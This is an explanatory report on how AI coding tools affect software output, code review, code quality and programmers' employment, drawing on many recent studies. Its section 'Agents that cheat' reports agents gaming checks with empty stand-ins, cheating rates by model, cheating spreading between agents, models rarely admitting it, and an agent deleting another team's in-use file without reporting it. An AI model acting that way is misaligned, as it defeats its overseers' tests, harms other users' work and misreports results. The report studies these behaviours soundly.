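The extra apps didn't bring extra use. For the three stores with usage data, Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. Between 2024 and 2025, the totals were roughly stable for Apple and Google Play and kept falling for Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

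Demirer and colleagues conclude that the new apps aren't helping people find software that suits them better, since such apps would have attracted at least a modest audience. The falling share of apps with ten or more ratings doesn't quite show this. If the number of new apps doubles while that share falls from 21% to 14%, the number of apps with ten or more ratings still rises by a third. Stable total use is stronger evidence that AI has not yet produced a wave of popular new apps.

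It doesn't show that the new apps are bad. People have limited time for apps, and store rankings have limited space, so average use could fall even if quality stayed the same. Three months is also a short time for users to find an unknown app, and a rating is a poor measure of how much someone benefits from an app.

### What happened inside companies

Most commercial software never appears in a public GitHub project. Chen and Stratton (2026) studied it in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using data from Jellyfish, whose software helps companies track their engineering teams. The paper's August version covers about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and combines records of code, tasks, meetings and AI use.

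The firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted it with changes at firms that had not yet done so. The comparison works only if both groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depended largely on how long legal approval, security checks and trials took. But a firm that hurries to adopt agents may be changing other things at the same time.

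After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Earlier AI assistants had much smaller effects, and only their 9% rise in commits was statistically significant. These gains are smaller than those on GitHub partly because they average over everyone at a firm, including people who never used the tools.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved issues and epics in Jira, a task-tracking program. A team resolves an issue when the work is in use, and an epic when a whole feature or project is complete. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases were not statistically significant, and the estimates ruled out an increase of more than 12%. To check whether teams were taking on bigger issues, which would hide a real gain, Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer.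 The average predicted time did not change.

They updated the paper in November. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that the new version covers 655 firms and runs to August 2026. A German podcast episode about the study, Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), gives the same number of firms. Lines of code were now up 44%, pull requests 35.7% and resolved issues 13.7%, though the increase in resolved issues was borderline significant.

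The August finding that finished work had barely grown no longer looks secure, because the new estimate is higher than the largest gain consistent with the August results. Possible reasons include better agents in the extra five months and the change in the sample of firms. Pull requests still grew more than twice as much as resolved issues, so the gap between code and finished work remains.

Chen and Stratton trace the gap to code review. In the August version, reviews took longer and drew more comments after firms adopted agents, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. Woodruff reports the November figures, a 56% rise in the time from submitting a pull request to getting approval and a 39% rise in comments per change.

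Developers describe the same problem. Kerner reports that in the LeadDev survey, half of respondents said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 45% said review capacity was their biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, but Chen and Stratton's evidence comes from records of review times, not opinions.

### Employment at the same firms

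Firms could use agents to produce about the same amount of software with fewer people. In the August version, Chen and Stratton counted each firm's workers using LinkedIn profiles and found no sign of this. They estimated that adopting agents had no effect on total employment and ruled out a fall of more than 2.9%.

They counted engineers by activity on Jellyfish. The estimated effect of AI on the number of engineers was also close to zero but much less precise, ruling out only a fall of more than 13.8%. The result is therefore compatible with a firm of 200 engineers losing 27 of them because of AI. The figures also don't cover firms outside the sample or show effects on particular age groups, which wider labour-market studies cover better.

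### Why the gain shrinks at each stage

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model, in which the stages that AI doesn't help with hold back the rest. In the model, software passes through the six stages in the table above, from lines of code to releases. At every stage after the first, people combine what the previous stage produced with their own effort, such as checking, coordinating and deciding. A tool that only helps write lines of code gives people at the next stage more material but no more time to handle it.

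Two numbers determine how much of a gain at one stage carries through to the next stage's output. The first, w, is the weight of the material from the previous stage. If w is 0.5, 1% more material raises the stage's output by about 0.5%. The second, the elasticity of substitution (σ), measures how easily extra material can replace human effort. If σ is zero, extra material can't replace any effort, just as extra car bodies are useless without engines. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so extra code hardly replaces the work of the people who have to handle it.

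If the amount of material grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by this factor:

[w × A^ρ + (1 − w)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 0.25, ρ is −3. Suppose code and human effort have equal weights, so w is 0.5, and the amount of code doubles. Then A^ρ is 2^(−3), or 0.125. The part in brackets is 0.0625 + 0.5 = 0.5625, and raising this to the power −1/3 gives 1.21. Doubling the code therefore increases the stage's output by only 21%.

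As the amount of code grows without limit, A^ρ approaches zero and output approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26 times its starting level. More code alone therefore can't raise output by more than about 26%. If σ were 1, doubling the code would raise output by 41%, and there would be no upper limit.

The equal weights are only illustrative. The weight that best fits the data is about 0.75, which gives a 43% gain from doubling the code and a limit of 59%. But those figures are for one stage, and part of the gain disappears at each later stage.

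Autocomplete is the simplest test of the model because it only helps with writing lines of code. The table compares the model's predictions with what Demirer and colleagues measured. The predictions start from autocomplete's 228% gain in lines, with the formula applied once for each later stage.

| Stage | Gain from the formula | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
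| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

Demirer and colleagues chose w and σ to fit these five measurements, so the close match is not independent proof. With unlimited code, the same calculation still predicts only about a 9% rise in releases. If the model is right, developers in 2022 were already getting nearly all the extra releases they could get from writing lines faster. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, which fits the idea that they also help with later stages such as preparing commits and pull requests.

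The model's least realistic assumption is that people put the same effort into every stage as before. Demirer and colleagues assume this to keep the mathematics manageable, but acknowledge that developers would shift their time in practice. Firms already seem to be shifting time from writing code to reviewing it. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's November version, the estimated labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and the estimated labour spent on review rose by 43.4%.

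Amdahl's law allows for this shift because it assumes that developers spend the time they save on the rest of the work. In the blog post *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, muratbuffalo (2026) calculated that the paper's results would fit Amdahl's law if AI had sped up about a third of the work. Making that third instant would raise output by about 50%, far more than the 9% limit in the weak-link model. Both models limit the gain in output, but the size of the limit depends heavily on how freely people can move between tasks.

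### What the counts leave out

The number of releases is a coarse measure of finished work. A version with 50 improvements counts the same as one with a single bug fix, and a team that releases once a month on a fixed schedule will show no gain however much it adds. Many websites change continuously without formal releases on GitHub. Some of the missing gain could therefore be in larger or better releases, which Demirer and colleagues couldn't measure directly.

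Jira issues are closer to individual pieces of useful work, but teams decide how big an issue is and which ones are worth doing. Counting pull requests is even less reliable because managers can ask for more of them, as one company did when it set out to double its total.

The GitHub data mostly miss internal software, including programs that companies build for their own staff. Chen and Stratton's study fills much of that gap, and they found a similar pattern, so the pattern is unlikely to be limited to public projects. But all the firms they studied use Jellyfish, and Woodruff suspects that companies willing to pay for such a product are more disciplined than most. Neither study would count the small tools that office workers make with agents and never share, the kind of software Dix expects to multiply.

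The gains could also be real but delayed. Jellyfish suggested this when it announced a preliminary version of Chen and Stratton's study, which had also found no significant increase in finished features. Jellyfish also suggested that teams might be spending the time they save on testing or old problems, and that companies might be using AI on low-risk jobs such as bug backlogs instead of the features customers want most.

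Firms have needed time to adapt to other kinds of AI. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021 to study industrial AI in American manufacturing. It reduced productivity and profits at first, especially in older businesses, before bringing longer-term gains. A factory has to rearrange machines and stock, so a software firm might adapt faster. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives across the economy and also found a mismatch between AI's apparent benefits and measured productivity. They think firms are probably still waiting for the revenue from AI. Most firms had done little beyond buying subscriptions, so many have hardly begun to reorganise.

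Demirer told Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that companies still use workflows from before AI. He recommends smaller teams, which need less coordination, and more people on merging, releasing and maintaining software. However, hiring can't quickly fix a review bottleneck, because new staff need time to learn the code. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's November data, 82.8% of reviews came from people who already knew the code.

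The studies are also old by AI standards. Demirer and colleagues studied people who adopted agents in 2025 and followed their work only until March 2026. Even within that period, the effect of Claude Code on its earliest users rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Chen and Stratton's updated data run to August 2026 and include some newer models, but neither study covers the models released in autumn 2026. The data are a good guide to what happened while people still did most of the reviewing, but we can learn little from them about how much the latest agents can do.

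### If agents took over review and release

The steep drop from commits to releases is the finding that would change most. Autonomous agents already break the pattern at the pull request stage. They raise pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%, because they can submit pull requests themselves. When an agent's work ends earlier in the process, there are more stages left where people can become the bottleneck.

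In the weak-link model, finished output would double if agents doubled what a team could do at every stage, including review and release. If agents did unlimited work on everything except the final release, which people still prepared at the old pace, releases could rise by at most 59% with the best-fitting weight. Most of the potential gain therefore depends on agents also taking over the final release.

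Chen and Stratton reach a similar conclusion with their own model. Woodruff reports that they simulated software output up to 2031. If review keeps its current pace, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341.4%. These are simulations rather than forecasts of what companies will do, but they show how much output depends on the speed of review.

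In the same November data, 79.1% of firms had adopted AI review tools, yet people still did most of the reviewing. AAIF's *code is cheap proof is the bottleneck* describes a company that has gone further, A Place for Mom, whose developers used agents from the start to build a platform called Grace. Several agents review its changes in ten stages. In ten months, the team merged 2,822 of its 3,478 pull requests, or 81%. That shows a team can keep up a fast pace with agents doing much of the review, but there is no comparison with building the platform another way, and merged pull requests don't measure how much users benefited.

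People still have work to do besides review. Willison (2026) quotes an analysis that says the real bottlenecks are deciding what to build, verifying it and taking responsibility for it, and understanding the code and the business well enough to do both. Willison says that AI already helps him decide and verify, but that his value still depends on how deeply he understands the problem. If he is right, a team whose agents approved and released every change would still be limited by how quickly its members could work out what was worth building.

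Faster review and release might not change the app-store finding. Agents could help if new apps go unused because developers didn't have time to test and improve them. But if people have no time for more apps, publishing them faster will only add to the number that hardly anyone uses.

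## Whether the code is checked and holds up

In Chen and Stratton's study, people still did most of the reviewing, which held back the extra code. A company can let more changes through by having people review fewer of them. For *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used records provided by a company that did this, covering 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

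### A company that ordered twice the output

The company, which the study doesn't name, sells customer-support software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed them a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within 12 months. The company paid for the tools and didn't limit their use, so the researchers treat its results as an upper bound on what other firms should expect.

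The company reached the target in April 2026, the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests that month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. Spending on Claude Code had risen from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856.

This doesn't show that AI doubled output, because the early adopters had submitted far more pull requests than their colleagues even before they used AI. Comparing users with non-users would therefore exaggerate AI's effect, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it. They adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a rise of 30%, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22, a rise of 10%. The estimated effect is 1.3 divided by 1.1, or about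 18%.

Their preferred model works with logarithms, so that effects multiply:

log(monthly pull requests) = developer's usual level + effect of that month + 0.11 (if using AI) + 0.025 × log(1 + AI-written lines so far)

The 0.11 corresponds to a 12% rise in output when a developer starts using AI, since e^0.11 is about 1.12. The last term is the gain from further use, which by April 2026 had multiplied output by about another 1.31, for a total of 1.46x. The rest of the doubling came from changes that affected everyone in the same month. These may include some effects of AI, since most developers were using it by then.

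The size of the effect is uncertain. Developers who produce more also accumulate more AI-written lines, so heavy AI use may partly result from high output. Two stricter methods put the average effect at about 14% and 18%, and neither estimate was significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time, but they are more confident that AI raised output than of the size of the increase.

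The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make it unlikely that developers simply gamed the target, but don't show that the extra code was useful.

Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories (separately stored projects) created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a rise that could be due to chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, the result fits METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed developers down on mature projects they knew well.

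### Who looked at the changes

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Automated review filled most of the gap.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of pull requests tripled, so the number with no human review grew roughly ninefold.

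About half of all pull requests had a human approval with no comment, both before and after. But the typical reviewer gave about twice as many silent approvals as before, while still commenting on only about three pull requests a month. It looks as if reviewers handled much of the extra load by reading less closely, as Lemmer-Webber predicted, although a silent approval may also come from someone who read the code carefully and found nothing wrong. Part of the change was also due to company policy, because late in the study the company began letting AI approve some changes automatically.

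When people did review AI-authored changes, they don't seem to have rushed. These changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also drew about 9% more human comments.

The gap is even larger in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests that people made with and without AI agents in the same projects. Among merged pull requests, 79% of the AI-assisted ones had no comment or review from another person, compared with about 20% of the rest. Newcomers normally get plenty of feedback, but those who used AI got the least of anyone. Some of these newcomers may have been regular contributors using a second username, which the study didn't check for.

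By contrast, people commented on or reviewed nearly all the pull requests that agents submitted under their own accounts, and merged only 55% of them. Reviewers may be warier of a bot's name than of a colleague's, even if an agent wrote the code in both cases. Gao and colleagues suspect that people used AI mostly for easy jobs, which would also explain some of the light review.

### Why reverts are a weak test of quality

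A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier one. At the company, reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests at the end of the study than at the start, and a developer's own share didn't rise after they adopted AI. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems reasonable, because if AI agents had constantly broken the product, people would have had to undo many of the agents' changes.

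But a steady share of a growing total still means more reverts. By the model's estimate, reverts per developer had increased 1.4 times by April 2026, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Customers could therefore have run into more faulty changes than before, even though each change was no more likely to be faulty.

A team also reverts a change only if someone notices the problem, traces it to that change and decides that undoing it is better than repairing it. Agents make repairs easier, so teams may now fix problems they would once have reverted. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, while new features rose 2.1 times. The researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old bugs or for new ones introduced by agents.

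The study did look for signs of bad code. In the week after an AI-authored change was merged, the developer who submitted it was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But the developer was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so the extra fixes probably reflect a busy developer rather than bad code. This test misses fixes by other people and any made after the two weeks the study examined.

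Some of the worst problems, like the addresses left in the shop's backup, may not lead to a revert for years. Code becoming harder to understand would not raise the revert rate either, because such code can still work well.

### Technical debt in open-source projects

Programmers use "technical debt" for design choices that are quick to make but create more work later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with the company study, looked for technical debt in GitHub projects. It compared 806 projects that had adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. The researchers identified adopters by the settings files that Cursor users often save in a project.

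In the first month, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain was gone after two months. Two signs of technical debt lasted longer. Warnings from SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely problems, rose by 30%, and cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is for people to follow, rose by 42%.

Both figures are totals for the whole project, so they tend to rise as it grows. If a project goes from 10,000 lines and 100 warnings to 13,000 lines and 130 warnings, warnings rise 30% but the number per line stays the same. After the researchers accounted for the growth in code, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9%. Most of the debt would therefore be expected from writing that much code by any method, though it arrived sooner with Cursor.

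In the same model, technical debt appears to slow later work, but not enough to explain how quickly the gain vanished. Code complexity would have had to increase roughly threefold to cancel the speedup. He and colleagues think many developers became frustrated and stopped using Cursor. A leftover settings file wouldn't show that they had stopped.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used almost the same method to study agents that submit pull requests. Most of the projects adopted the agents in the spring and early summer of 2025.

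| Change after adopting agents | No earlier sign of AI tools (401 projects) | Already used an AI code editor (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +77% | -6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

The right-hand column is more worrying because complexity rose without developers adding more code. However, complexity in those projects was already higher than expected two months before developers began using the agents, so something else may have caused part of the rise. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their findings agree with the Cursor study, but this is weaker support than it looks because the two studies share researchers, methods and a scanning program.

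### An experiment with the next developer

Complexity scores only predict that code will be hard to change. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) directly tested how hard code was to change, with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Other participants then each received one of the finished versions at random to extend without AI.

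The second group of developers took about the same time whether or not the original author had used AI, and their code didn't differ significantly in quality. The researchers measured quality partly with a score from CodeScene, the company where Borg works. Their analysis suggests that any benefit from the original author's use of AI was small at most and very uncertain.

This is the best evidence here on whether AI use made code harder for the next person to work on, because the versions were assigned at random. But the experiment took place in late 2024, mostly before coding agents. The developers who used AI directed their assistants closely, and the code went through only one round of later changes.

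### Why the results differ

The studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because they used different tools and measured different things:

| Study | AI tools | Code | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, company | Cursor and Claude Code, 2025–26 | One company's products | Reverts, and fixes within two weeks | No sudden drop in quality |
| He and colleagues, Cursor | Cursor, 2024–25 | Open-source projects | Warnings and complexity over months | Both rose, mostly because the code grew |
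| Agarwal and colleagues | Agents, mostly from 2025 | Open-source projects | Warnings and complexity over months | Complexity rose, but the cause is less certain |
| Borg and colleagues | Assistants, late 2024 | One Java application | Time and quality when someone else extended it | No clear difference |

The company's results are compatible with those from open source, because a program can become much harder to follow without any changes being reverted. The experiment is compatible with them too. One AI-assisted feature may be as easy to extend as a hand-written one, but hundreds of them, each built on the last, may leave a program that nobody understands. Technical debt may build up more slowly in firms, though, because they often have compulsory tests and reviews that volunteer projects lack.

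The company's developers gained little in the older repositories, so the overall results mostly describe newer code. Older programs contain more decisions whose reasons nobody wrote down, and a careless change there could do more harm.

Complexity may also matter less if agents do the maintenance. The complexity scores estimate how hard code is for people, and the developers in Borg's experiment had to extend code without AI. If agents can safely change code that people find baffling, some of this complexity may never cause problems. None of these studies tested whether they can, and none followed agent-written code for several years.

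### How well agents review code

If people read less of the code, much depends on the agents that review it in their place. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had confirmed. Human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs before merging, and the rest were found only afterwards.

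In its top five comments, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs, at about $3 per review. It found 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The older Opus 4.6 found 47.7% overall. Because models are improving this fast, today's may well do better.

Yang and colleagues also report that people and the best agent together would have caught 82.1% of the bugs. That figure follows from how they chose the bugs. People get credit for all of one half and the agent finds 64.2% of the other half, which averages to 82.1%. It shows that agents catch many bugs that people miss, but it doesn't measure how a real team would perform. The test also counted only the known bugs that agents found, so it doesn't show how much time false alarms would waste.

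The agents did considerably worse on 800 changes from two very large private repositories. Reviewers could spot 46% of the open-source bugs from the changed lines alone, but only 23% of the private ones. The rest required running the program, looking at other files or knowing more about the project. Yet running code made up only about 8% of the agents' steps.

The agents also accepted explanations of the code too readily. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both explained what the condition was supposed to do. An agent may now write the code, the comment and the description, so a reviewing agent could accept another agent's mistaken account of its own work.

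The results offer some support for Dave Thomas's view that tidy habits help agents too. Agents were less likely to find a bug in a large change, or in one that mixed several kinds of file. The project's total size made no clear difference. Human reviewers were much better than agents at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, so a company that replaces human reviewers with agents may weaken its main defence against the kind of complexity that grew in the open-source projects.

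### Agents that cheat

Agents also sometimes get around a check instead of doing the job, which AI researchers call reward hacking. They did this with the empty stand-ins in the Bun rewrite.

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest figure, 62.8%, was for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, also gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

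Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report this. Anyone who checked only the free space would have thought the agent had succeeded.

The choice of model therefore matters a great deal when nobody reads the code. At these rates, an agent given 20 tasks a day would cheat about once every six working days with GPT-6.2 Astra, about four times a week with Claude Fable 5.2 and more than 12 times a day with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Real projects may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than the test scenarios, so the ranking is probably more useful than the exact rates.

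Instructions also affect whether agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. A team that stops reading code and relies on tests its agents can see creates much the same conditions.

Cheating also spread between agents working on the same problem. Of those that saw another agent's cheat succeed, 94% also cheated. After an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, fewer agents cheated, but 34% still did. A team may therefore need to refuse to merge a bad solution and also remove it from the agents' shared records.

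Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable safeguard. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports on security tests of five models by the British government's AI Security Institute. All five tried forbidden shortcuts, and when asked afterwards, they called the behaviour wrong less than half the time. The institute warns that cheating could mislead users most where success is hard to verify.

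### When checking results can replace reading code

Checking what the code does is a good substitute for reading it when the check is reliable and the agent can't alter it. The tests for the Bun and Ladybird translations came close to meeting that standard. For new features, a team can write some of the tests separately and hide them from the agent. An agent that has only learned to satisfy the visible tests will probably fail the hidden ones.

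The possible faults also have to show up in what the program does, but a security hole or a design that makes later changes difficult may not. To find these, a team still needs someone to read the relevant code or a tool built to detect that particular problem.

Mistakes must also be easy to undo. Reverting restores the old code, but it doesn't bring back customer records that the new code deleted or make leaked data private again. Yang and colleagues similarly accept changes without human review only when the changes are narrow and would do little harm if they went wrong.

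Many everyday changes meet these conditions, such as a new chart on an internal page or the simple jobs that Willison no longer reviews. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes don't need human review and to keep track of code that people no longer read.

A team can test whether it chose well by reading a random sample of the changes that skipped review. Suppose its reviewers read 300 and find no serious problems. If 1% of all such changes had a serious problem that the reviewers would recognise, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The team could be fairly confident that the rate of such problems is below 1%. The sample wouldn't reveal problems that the reviewers can't recognise or that they miss by reading carelessly.

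## What happens to programmers' jobs and training

A company that checks a sample of its unread code changes needs people who can recognise a serious problem. Whether it can still find such people in ten years depends on how many programmers employers keep and how beginners learn the job.

"Coding is over" could mean that people stop writing code by hand, that employers need fewer programmers, or that beginners can no longer get a first job. These can happen separately. There could be more programmers than ever even if they direct agents instead of typing code, though Lawson would still miss the typing. An occupation can also stay about the same size for years while employers hire few beginners, as long as the people already in it don't leave.

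### When cheaper software means more programmers

If each program takes less work, fewer people are needed to write the same programs. But software also becomes cheaper, so customers may order more of it. The French Treasury paper *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) describes both effects and concludes that the net result is still uncertain.

The number of programming jobs depends on how many programs people want and how much labour each one takes. Suppose customers order 1,000 programs a year and each takes ten months of a programmer's time, or 10,000 months in all. Now suppose AI cuts the time per program to five months.

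| Programs ordered | Programmer-months needed | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 7,500 | -25% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | None |
| 3,000 | 15,000 | +50% |

Halving the labour per program therefore reduces the number of jobs unless demand at least doubles. More generally, if labour per program falls to a fraction f of what it was, jobs increase only if demand grows by a factor of more than 1/f.

Customers respond to the price, which usually falls by less than the labour needed. If programmers' pay makes up 60% of the price, halving the labour can lower the price by only 30%, and that cut would have to double sales to keep the amount of programming work the same. The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. It would have to be about 1.9 in this example, compared with 1 if programmers' pay were the whole price.

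So far, the labour needed for finished software seems to have fallen by much less than half. In Chen and Stratton's November data, firms resolved 13.7% more issues after adopting agents. If that figure is right, the same work would take about 12% fewer people, and demand would have to grow by only 13.7% to keep them all employed. In their August version, Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment, though their estimate for engineers was imprecise. If agents took over review and release, the potential job losses and gains would both be larger.

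Some evidence suggests that AI helps firms grow. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that employment and sales at French firms rose after the firms adopted AI. Employment grew with some uses, such as IT security, and fell with others, such as administrative work. But the study covers all kinds of AI, not just coding tools. Firms that adopt AI may also be taking customers from competitors that then shrink, so their growth doesn't prove that the whole industry employs more people.

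Demand for software may not surge, since app stores offered far more apps and people didn't use apps more. Companies may want more internal software, but office workers might make much of it themselves with agents, as Dix expects, in which case the extra demand would create few jobs for programmers.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the largest recent American study, found little change in total employment but a growing gap among young workers. It used records from the payroll company ADP. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The researchers scored each occupation by how much of its work a language model could help with, then sorted the occupations into five groups from least to most exposed.

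Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three rose by about 10%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that young people's employment in the more exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed ones. For every 100 young workers at the start, there are now 89 in the more exposed jobs, which is 19% below the 110 in the less exposed ones. The gap was 15% in July 2025. About half of the 19% comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs.

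Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but didn't dismiss them more often, and fewer left or lost those jobs than before. A firm that stops hiring beginners will soon have fewer employees under 26 even if it dismisses nobody, because its current employees get older.

The fall was steepest in occupations where people mostly have Claude do tasks for them, and young people's employment showed no similar decline in occupations where people mostly work through tasks with it. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they describe a pattern and don't estimate how much of it AI caused.

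The 19% covers every exposed occupation, including customer service and office work, not just programming. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the results, so young programmers can't be the main reason for the gap. They could be doing better or worse than the average.

After ChatGPT's release, base pay rose somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, although the difference later shrank. If firms mainly stopped hiring the lowest-paid juniors, average pay for the younger group would rise without anyone getting a raise, so the faster growth isn't clear evidence of strong demand for beginners.

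The timing makes it less likely that coding tools caused the whole decline. The difference in hiring appeared after 2022, but agents weren't widely used until 2025, and Chen and Stratton found that earlier assistants had much smaller effects on output. If AI reduced the hiring of junior programmers in 2023, employers were probably acting on what they expected the tools to do.

### Other reasons for weak junior hiring

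Several other things happened at about the same time. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then slowed down. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, which made it more expensive for firms to expand. A change in US tax law that year stopped companies from deducting the full cost of software development immediately. Iscenko and Millet (2026) consider the AI explanation of the earlier Stanford results flawed and suggest that Brynjolfsson and colleagues test interest rates as an alternative.

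Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these causes by comparing occupations that were similar in other ways. The table gives the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for people aged 22 to 25. This comparison differs from the one behind the 19% and uses firms with records going back to 2018.

| What the comparison accounts for | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
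|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 (not significant) |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, at least as this study measures them, but education may explain half. Graduates who studied during the pandemic may have learned less, which would make employers reluctant to hire them regardless of what AI could do. But AI may be best at the knowledge people learn from textbooks. In that case, accounting for education hides part of AI's effect, and the larger estimate is closer to the truth.

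The role of remote work is harder to settle. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They argue that it is premature to blame AI, because the jobs most exposed to it are often jobs people can do from home. Employers might hesitate to hire a beginner who has to learn the work alone at home.

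Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a smaller role for remote work than Lambert and Schindler did, possibly because they used payroll records instead of online professional profiles and advertisements. The gap also exists in jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, so remote work is unlikely to be the only cause.

These tests are weaker evidence about programmers. A tax rule on software development can't explain why firms hire fewer young receptionists, so it can't explain the general pattern, but it could explain part of a fall in the hiring of junior programmers. The same is true of the technology industry's overhiring.

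The pandemic also affected the comparison before ChatGPT existed. Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs rose sharply relative to the least exposed until mid-2020, then fell back. By November 2022 it had returned to about its earlier relative level. If the decline were only a return to normal, it should have stopped then, but the gap has kept growing.

A bigger problem is that the gap looks much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the true gap could have been zero. ADP's sample has too many large firms and very few with fewer than ten employees, so some of the missing beginners may have found work at small companies.

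### What other countries found

France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Fewer contracts ended as well, and total employment at firms that used AI heavily didn't differ significantly from that at other firms. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

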